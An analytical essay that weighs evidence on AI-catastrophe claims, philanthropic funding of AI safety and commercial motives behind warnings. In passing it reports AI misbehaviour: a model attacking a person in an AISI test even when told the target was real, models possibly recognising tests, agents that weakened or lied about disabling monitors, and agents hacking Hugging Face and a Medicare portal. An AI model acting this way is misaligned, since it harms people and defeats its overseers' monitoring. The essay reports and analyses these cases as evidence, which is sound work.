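*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute tested an obvious excuse for the attacks, that the model thought the target was part of the exercise. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the attacks, as it should have if a misunderstanding had caused them. Yet when the testers asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

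The result fits Russell's reply to Rodney Brooks that a program could understand that it was causing trouble and still not treat that as a reason to stop.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which is encouraging. Their outputs also described the scenario as a test more often, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test, and the rate of attacks in real use could be higher.

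In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training that had made them well behaved. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

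Sceptics can fairly cite METR's conclusion that present risk is low. But METR's reason for it is much less reassuring about later models, because the protection it relies on shrinks as models become more capable.

The modest version of (b) has therefore passed a test it could have failed, but the strong version remains open. An agent that lies about switching off a monitor has deceived someone, but nobody has found a model that hid a stable aim while it waited for more power. Nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule out such an aim, either.

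### Did the advocates make their own predictions come true?

Sceptics can object that much of this confirmation comes from the advocates themselves. People who had absorbed their ideas founded or funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so helped fulfil the forecast that someone would build very capable AI. Language models learn from text that includes decades of stories and essays about scheming machines, so some of the misbehaviour may be imitation. The testers often come from the same circles. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, and OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving had helped to start it and, according to Smith, had granted it $36 million the previous November.

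For (a), the objection reduces the credit the forecasters deserve, but it doesn't make the forecast less true. Someone who predicts a bridge and then builds it has shown skill at building. But wanting to build something doesn't make it possible. In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute wanted to create a transhuman AI and failed, while the companies that succeeded used methods he had been dismissive of.

On (b), imitation would explain where the behaviour came from, but the claim is only that systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to weaken its monitoring. The cause does affect what companies can do about future systems. If stories about rebellious machines cause most of the trouble, companies could remove them from the training text, and the problem might shrink. That won't help much if the behaviour comes from rewarding systems for finishing tasks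 by any means.

The worry about testers is the most serious of these, because a contrived enough situation can make almost any system look bad. Suppose, to use invented figures, that testers looking for misbehaviour would find some in 90% of models if (b) were true and in 60% if it were false. A positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A test provides stronger evidence when its design allows the opposite result, as the replay with Mythos did. If the model had stopped attacking when told that its target was real, the institute would have had to report that its first result was probably a misunderstanding.

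Incidents outside tests depend even less on the testers' expectations. The Australian government was not trying to confirm a theory about AI when an agent entered its Medicare portal, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep its 19 cases quiet. The confirmation is not fully independent, but enough of it comes from people who had no stake in the theory, or had a stake in it being false, that the objection does not defeat the modest version of (b).

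Advocates can use the same reasoning in their own defence. If their warnings led companies to train models more carefully, then the models' good behaviour today is partly a result of those warnings and is weaker evidence against them. As in other cases of averted harm, advocates would need the same kind of evidence that scientists had for the ozone layer, such as a comparison with similar models whose makers took no precautions.

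### Catastrophe and near-certainty

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and claim (c), that one could, remains untested. If METR is right that present models lack the ability to cause one, we would have seen no catastrophe by now whether (c) is true or false. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence for either side.

Success with (a) and (b) still raises the probability of (c), because (c) depends on them:

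P(catastrophe) = P(a) × P(b, given a) × P(catastrophe, given a and b)

Suppose someone in 2009 had put these at 50%, 40% and 10%, which multiply to 2%. If the evidence since then has raised the first two to 90% each, the total legitimately rises fourfold, to about 8%. But it can't exceed 10% without evidence about the last step, however likely the first two claims become. A person who moves from 2% to 50% because the advocates "were right about AI" has assumed that the last step is also more likely, without testing it.

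Short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not show whose estimates of long-term risks to trust. Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had close to zero correlation with those estimates, so the most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly moved either side. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level general AI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

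Claim (d), that catastrophe is nearly certain by default, has even less support from tests. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could stake his view on something surprising, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world. Ordinary progress can't confirm a theory that predicts such progress until shortly before the disaster, though the theory might still be true.

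The rules of probability also limit what either side can claim from tests of current models. Let E be the discovery of misbehaviour in such a test. Then

P(d) = P(d, given E) × P(E) + P(d, given no E) × P(no E)

The probability of (d) today is an average of what it would be after each possible result, so if misbehaviour would raise it, good behaviour has to lower it. An advocate who cites the Mythos attacks in support of (d) should lower their estimate somewhat when newer models attack less. They can discount the good behaviour by replying that a dangerous AI would behave well while it was weak, but then the earlier attacks can't be strong evidence for (d) either.

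People who have thought about AI for as long as Yudkowsky reject (d). At a debate in January 2026, he repeated that if anyone builds a superintelligence whose workings nobody understands, everyone dies. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) reports that Anders Sandberg, a researcher who knew him from the Extropian days, thought the risks were real but that several imperfect layers of defence might be enough. Max More argued that too much caution could be dangerous. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* adds that Yudkowsky now regards his old project of "Friendly AI" as a failure, because companies build systems they can't see into. If so, part of his case for (d) depends on how AI is built today and would weaken if researchers learned to understand what goes on inside a model.

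### The scorecard

| Claim | Who and when | What would have refuted it | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Very capable AI within decades | Vinge, 1993, among others | Chips ceasing to improve in the early 2000s, or AI still confined to narrow tasks by 2030 | Borne out for much intellectual work; open for superhuman ability at everything |
| A small team builds transhuman AI by 2020 | Yudkowsky, 2001 | The date passing without it | False |
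| Design matters far more than computing power | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Progress that depends on huge spending on chips | Mostly wrong |
| Uploaded brains come before other human-level AI | Hanson, 2008 | Machine learning getting there first | Very probably wrong |
| One AI jumps far ahead within weeks or hours | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Several companies passing human ability at AI research in gradual steps | Not seen so far, still open |
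| (b), modest version: capable systems sometimes pursue unintended aims and get round limits | Wiener, 1960; Omohundro, 2007 | Agents that make mistakes but stop once they know they are doing harm | Borne out |
| (b), strong version: a system hides its aim until it is powerful | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Reliable inspection of much stronger models finding no hidden aims | Open |
| (c) AI could cause a catastrophe | Good, 1959, and many since | Systems with the ability to cause one running for many years under weak safeguards without doing so | Untested |
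| (d) Catastrophe is nearly certain with current methods | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A superintelligence built with those methods that leaves people alive and in control | Untested, and disputed among advocates |

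## Weigh philanthropic money and social networks as the cause of acceptance

Claim (c), that AI could cause a catastrophe, is still untested, so many people take it seriously because of who endorses it. Those endorsements are much weaker evidence if donors' money produced them.

One argument is that philanthropic money caused the acceptance of AI risk. Twenty-five years ago hardly anyone worried about AI. Then a few rich people began to worry and paid for the institutes that worked out the arguments, the conferences where scientists heard them, the courses that turned students into safety researchers, and the fellowships that put some of those researchers into government. On this view, the belief would have spread with that much help even if it were false, so its spread is almost no evidence that it is true.

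The donors describe their role in much the same way. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", beginning in 2015, among the funder's biggest successes. When Smith asked Alexander Berger whether organisations like Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy, Berger said that Redwood and the work around it clearly would not.

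### What the donors gave

Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1 million over about a decade, which mattered a great deal to an organisation that spent roughly half a million dollars a year. Jaan Tallinn was also giving by 2011. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave a much larger sum, $10 million, to the Future of Life Institute, mostly for research grants that academics could apply for. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) put the whole field's funding for 2016 at about $6.6 million, with the largest share going to the Singularity Institute under its new name, MIRI. In 2017 MIRI also received gifts from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency, according to Timelines Wiki.

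By then Open Philanthropy was becoming the dominant donor. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reconstructs grants up to 2024 from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX fund until his exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reports its own totals for later years in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

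| Year | Donor | AI safety funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | $10 million, spent over several years | – |
| 2016 | All sources | About $6.6 million | Farquhar |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About $32 million, February to August | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
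| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | About $46 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving |

Part of the jump after 2023 comes from a change in definition. The funder's $168 million for 2024 includes security work and efforts to bring people into the field, while a narrower outside count for that year came to $63.6 million. Outside estimates for 2025 are about $400 million, a little higher than the funder's own figure. Funding has clearly grown since then, as Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

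In 2016, a few million dollars a year was enough to support most of the people working on AI risk, and whoever supplied that money could shape what they worked on. Comparing these sums with the AI industry's far larger spending doesn't answer the debunking explanation, because money spent on data centres doesn't pay anyone to think about extinction. Technology companies are investing about $650 billion to $700 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, and $1 billion is about 0.15% of that.

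### Selection, friendship and citation

Money can spread a belief without changing anyone's mind, by determining who enters a field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) opens with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, finds the online forums, and takes a job building language models. Later the student notices that the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and politicians think about AI.

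One route into the field is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. It grew out of a student project that received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. Coefficient Giving reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each and admits 4% to 7% of applicants. According to the same report, MATS says over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

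A made-up example shows how such a route can change a headcount. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer science students worry about AI catastrophe. Half of the worried students go into AI safety, along with 2% of the other 900. The field then has 50 worried recruits and 18 unworried ones, so about 74% of its members are worried, compared with 10% of the original students. Nobody has changed their mind or taken a bribe. A survey of this field would find strong agreement that AI is dangerous, but we could learn nothing about AI from that agreement.

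Donors can also recruit respected people. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, so very few people can decide whose views get more attention.

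Friendship and marriage work differently, because disagreeing can strain them. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, her brother Dario. Luke Muehlhauser went from running the Singularity Institute to directing Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, and by 2023 he also sat on Anthropic's board. Berger's wife works at MATS, as he disclosed in his letter. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings, and some who live with, date and talk online only to one another. To join the Alignment Forum, where many of them post their research, a newcomer has to win the trust of existing members, and working on the subject professionally isn't enough.

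Someone who relies on the AI safety community for work, friends and housing could lose all three if they stopped believing in the danger. But academics also marry one another and hire people they know, and nobody has measured how many doubters in AI safety keep quiet for fear of such losses.

Small circles can also make evidence look more plentiful than it is. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly work against their makers, to research on ape language in the 1970s. The ape researchers badly wanted their chimpanzees to talk, and they read too much into the animals' signs. The paper points out that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the studies that claim to find scheming. If ten papers cite one another and share authors, a reader who counts them as ten separate findings is counting some of the evidence several times.

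The best figures on this kind of insularity come from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased decisions. Then they traced who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers worked with other ethics researchers 68.2% of the time.

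The ethics camp, which includes many of the people who object to talk of extinction, is nearly as closed as the safety camp, so insularity can't count against only one side. The study may understate how insular the safety researchers are, because it left out preprints and forum posts, where they publish much of their work.

### Salaries in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the best-known investigation of this money. It focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology experts to spend a year or two in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon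 fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

The investigation also covered grants to think tanks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND, a large policy research institute, received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In the month of the first RAND grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed contacts a plan for licensing AI developers. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked his contacts to keep it off the public internet.

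Critics objected to the influence and the secrecy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of distant dangers would distract Congress from bias and misinformation.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy, does not steer fellows to particular offices, and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy said it took no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that many people it funds in AI policy don't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. RAND said Alstott's plan was unfinished and that RAND's rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions.

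An August 2022 Open Philanthropy description of the fellowship weakens the reply about screening. It said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This wording doesn't amount to a test of belief, but it would have attracted people who already took those risks seriously.

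The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had given Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used documents released under freedom of information law to show how Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought his former colleague Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House.

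Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so the donors weren't paying for his work in government. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He is best known for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which someone could support on military grounds while rejecting all four claims about AI risk.

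These grants can explain why senators heard about catastrophe from AI so early and so often. They also show why a politician's agreement adds little evidence that the danger is real. Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". If Romney simply trusted the witnesses, his fright is not independent support for their claims. The spending was also modest by Washington's standards. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

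Some accusations claim more than the evidence supports. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that the magazine The Argument took $1 million from Open Philanthropy and later praised a book saying that AI companies risk destroying humanity. But the grant was for journalism about economic growth, and many publications without such a grant also reviewed books on AI.

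### Which came first, the grant or the belief?

If money had led experts to believe in AI risk, we would expect them to change their minds after receiving a grant. Experts without grants should change their minds later than those with them, and the donors' employees should keep their doubts to themselves. The table shows the order of events for the best-known converts and for three people at the main funder.

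| Person | When the concern became public | Money from AI safety donors | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | By 2013 | Grant from Musk's gift in 2015, Open Philanthropy support for his Berkeley centre in 2016 | Belief first |
| Holden Karnofsky | Convinced by early 2015 | None to him, but he then directed grants | Belief first |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Open Philanthropy grant to his Montreal group in 2017 | Grant first, by six years |
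| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | None known | No grant |
| Alexander Berger | Gradually, over the past few years | Employed by the funder for over a decade | Salary first |
| Dylan Matthews | April 2026 | Joined the funder in 2025 | Salary first |

Money is a poor explanation for why Russell and Karnofsky accepted AI risk. It is a worse one for Hinton, who worked until May 2023 for Google, which had good reason to prefer that he stay silent. Bengio took a grant before he changed his mind, but he kept playing down the danger for years afterwards. He changed his mind in the same months as Hinton, who had no such funding, after ChatGPT and its successors surprised them both. The most likely cause is therefore something they both saw.

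Berger's case is mixed evidence that money leads to acceptance. He writes that he doubted for years that his colleagues' work on AI was as important as they thought, and that he changed his mind as AI kept exceeding his expectations. A decade of working for the funder hadn't persuaded him. But he now runs it, and its chief executive could hardly call its largest programme a mistake.

Matthews published his retraction after he joined Coefficient Giving, which is the order we would expect if money explained his change of mind. He works there on economic growth, not AI, and he may have changed his mind before he applied, but his essay still deserves less weight than it would have had in 2024.

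The collapse of FTX in November 2022, which closed the Future Fund, offers another test of whether money drove acceptance. Ahmed and colleagues credit Bankman-Fried's money with helping to push ideas about AI risk into the mainstream that year. If money had been the main cause, acceptance should have slowed after the collapse. Instead it sped up, and by the following May Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement on extinction. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, which suggests that progress in AI mattered more than grants. The test is imperfect because other donors kept giving. Late in 2022, Open Philanthropy granted $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. The grant helped the center publish Hinton's name alongside several hundred others, though it wasn't the source of his opinion.

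The comparison between funded and unfunded experts is limited evidence that money caused acceptance. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the study of AI catastrophe as "very fringe". So unfunded academics lagged, as the money explanation predicts, but they would also have lagged if the funded researchers had simply looked at the question sooner. Money also cannot account for the whole change around 2015. Peter (2016), in *The AI Safety Landscape*, thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had caused much of it. Donors helped to support Bostrom's institute, but readers such as Russell could judge the book's argument for themselves.

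Funded critics are easy to find. Transformer, which published the long complaint about insularity, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Oxford institute where David Thorstad worked. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could move its estimate of AI risk far enough in either direction, though it collapsed before it could pay. But donors can tolerate most of the funded criticism fairly easily, because it concerns the field's habits and methods, and very little of it argues that catastrophe is impossible.

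The donors may also have held back the most alarming version of the message. A commenter on the forum post *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* cites the activist Holly Elmore, who wrote that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI because they fear losing influence. If she is right, the funding has helped claim (c) more than claim (d), that catastrophe is nearly certain.

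All these checks count against the idea that donors bought the opinions of senior scientists. They count much less against a milder explanation, that donors looked for people who already agreed and helped them reach more people, because belief would then come before the grant every time, as it did with Russell. Even the milder explanation covers only how the concern spread, not where it came from. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning, recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, came long before any of these donors had money to give.

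### When ten endorsers count as two

Amplification is a reason to count fewer independent voices. Statisticians have a standard formula for measurements whose errors tend to go together, and it gives a rough idea of how many fewer:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of endorsers and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they make mistakes independently to 1 if they always make the same ones. Suppose ten researchers trained on the same programme, read the same forum and depend on the same donor, and *r* is 0.44. The effective number is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.44), or about 2.

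Suppose each independent endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten independent endorsements would raise the probability of a claim from 5% to about 75%, but ten that count as two would raise it only to about 11%. Recruiting more people from the same network hardly helps, because at this value of *r* even a thousand endorsers count as fewer than 2.3. Adding one endorser with no connection to the network would therefore raise the probability more than adding another 990 from within it.

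Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI safety. It depends on whether people in the network would make the same mistake for the same reason. Co-authorship figures can't show this, since people who write together may still think for themselves.

According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, which funds much of Redwood's work, so agreement between the two groups counts as less than two independent opinions. TNW adds that much of the next wave of donations is likely to come from shareholders in OpenAI and Anthropic, which would tie the investigators' income to the companies they investigate.

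Tracing the grants behind a paper is useful mainly to readers who have to take its conclusions on trust. Someone who can check an argument or a record of events doesn't need to discount it because of who paid for it. If the investigators publish what the agents did, step by step, other engineers can look for mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes how heavily the field relies on trust and reputation, and proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials so that outsiders can challenge the results.

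The same method gives a rough weight for the 2023 statement on extinction. Russell had reached his view a decade earlier, from inside the field, so he counts as one voice. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who changed their minds within months of each other, so together they count as more than one voice but fewer than two. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all had contact with the early AI risk circle and might add one more between them. That makes three or four independent voices among the best-known signers. At a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, they would raise a 5% chance to somewhere between 15% and 21%. Yann LeCun's disagreement brings it part of the way back down.

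## Weigh commercial motives behind warnings and behind scepticism

The heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement on extinction also sell AI, so critics suspect them of spreading fear for money. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander sorted the suspicion into three versions:

- **Hype.** A machine clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a customer's business, so fear advertises the product.
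- **Distraction.** News about extinction takes up space that could have gone to plagiarism or water use.
- **Regulatory capture.** If AI is too dangerous for most companies to handle, governments may let only a few well-connected ones build it.

All three are debunking explanations, since companies could profit in these ways even if AI were harmless. Their predictions differ, so we can partly check them against what happened in autumn 2026.

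### What the critics argued

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that the warnings haven't hurt business. This is weak evidence that the warnings work as hype, because business could also have held up if they had no commercial effect. AI shares fell during the September warnings, which counts against the idea that fear attracts investors, but a few days of share prices don't prove much either way.

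The fall in share prices appears in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* by Lennard (2026), a critic of the companies. She argues that talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for the executives whether or not they mean it. Her main evidence is that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

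But the executives also spoke within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, and two months after more than 1,100 AI company employees had asked for the means to slow down, so the timing is about as likely if they were sincere as if they meant to distract people. If they did mean to distract people, they failed. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". On his account, fear of extinction adds to anger about present harms.

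Philip Ball argues more subtly in his Prospect essay that the industry cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand. He says these men now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he isn't accusing them of lying. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) also argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, since most of their predictions have been wrong. Musk's and Yudkowsky's missed dates fit this claim, but the 2022 forecasting tournament doesn't, because its AI specialists predicted AI's progress more accurately than the superforecasters did.

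Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, finds it bizarre that an industry calls its product both inevitable and quite likely to exterminate us within a few years. He points out that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) are everywhere among both the people developing AI and the people warning about it. That overlap could explain the contradiction without any commercial motive, since people who feared AI went on to build it.

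The regulatory capture argument has supporters on the left and the right. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how governments regulate it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Such effects would be a serious objection to particular rules even if their proposers were all sincere, but they aren't evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

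To judge the accusation of capture, we need to look at what the companies asked for. Amodei's September essay warned that AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that Amodei wanted the top companies to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Legum calls these proposals "relatively toothless". If he is right, they would not shut out many rivals. Access for evaluators would mostly burden the leading companies. An agreed limit on the rate of progress is more suspicious, because it could help the leading company stay ahead.

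### Alexander's reply

Alexander considers all three versions clearly false, and he gives three reasons.

**Experts without company ties are about as concerned.** He cites the 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The survey result he quotes covers the whole sample, so it shows that worry is common outside the companies, but not that it is as common there as inside them. He also lists people who left OpenAI. Paul Christiano quit in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit and later put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. A wish to raise the company's value can't explain a warning from someone prepared to give up his shares in it.

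**Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.** On 27 October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he joined Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of how to reduce the danger from superintelligence, and the transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. The slowdown Amodei called for in 2026 closely resembles that plan, so he can hardly have invented it to protect Anthropic's market share.

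**The plot would be "incredibly dumb".** The falling share prices and the calls in Congress for regulation support this, but it is the weakest of the three reasons because companies sometimes pursue bad plans. For example, AI executives and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Critics cite Amodei's early contact with Yudkowsky's circle as a reason to distrust him, whereas Alexander cites it as evidence that he means what he says. Both can be right. Amodei already believed in AI risk in 2013, so he can't have adopted the belief to market Claude or because of anything he has since learned from Claude. What he has seen at Anthropic may have strengthened it, but his testimony is weaker evidence than that of someone who changed their mind after seeing the same things.

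A sincere warning can also be wrong. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, a sceptical piece written two days after Coxon resigned, Karpf (2026) accepts that the insiders believe what they are saying and that this "isn't just marketing hype", but he doesn't think their belief is a reason for the rest of us to share it.

Some invented numbers show how much sincerity is worth. Suppose an executive who wants to profit from fear would issue a warning whether or not AI was dangerous. A sincere executive would issue one 80% of the time if it was dangerous and 40% of the time if it wasn't. If we can't tell which kind of executive we are listening to and think both equally likely, the likelihood ratio of the warning is

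(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3.

That moves a 5% chance of danger to about 6%. If Alexander then persuades us that the executive is sincere, the ratio rises to 2 and the chance to about 9.5%. We no longer have to discount the testimony for suspected motives, but even without that discount it is only modest evidence.

### Who rises, and which remedies they favour

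Commercial motives can shape what we hear even if nobody lies. Two researchers might both think AI could kill everyone, but one concludes that nobody should build it, and the other that careful people must build it before careless ones do. Investors can fund only the second researcher's company. The first is likely to resign eventually, as Coxon did. After a few years, most of the people running AI companies will sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that they should be building it.

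Commercial motives can also matter inside a company. Hedley recalled that when he presented his plan, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Brockman's business-first faction usually won against Amodei's safety-first faction.

Commercial interest should make us more suspicious of a company's remedies than of its warnings. Legum found no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing its own development when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Amodei could reply that if Anthropic stopped alone, someone less careful would take the lead. That may be true, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to continue.

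Alexander is a party to this argument. In *Against SURA* (2026), he writes as a member of the AI safety community and criticises the idea that companies and employees who fear AI must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a global pause. If that proves impossible, he wants safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as they can, then pause together for as long as their lead lasts and use the time for safety research. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one.

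Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has admired Alexander since his teens but disagrees with him here. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares the plan with the openly domineering talk of some American technologists and concludes that both amount to "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a related complaint about the whole movement. Both men criticise the remedy. Buterin's objection is strongest if AI is dangerous, since a race to build something harmless would do little damage.

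### The money in the 2026 elections

Opposition to AI regulation has rich backers too. The best known is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The figures below come from Stan, Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, and Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

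| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025, with about $100 million | A few months later |
| Main backers | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to an associated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
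| November results | Lost all three competitive races it entered | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |

Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit must not spend its money on elections. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote an AI safety law, ran for Congress and lost his party's primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's money helped defeat Bores but did little against the policy he supported.

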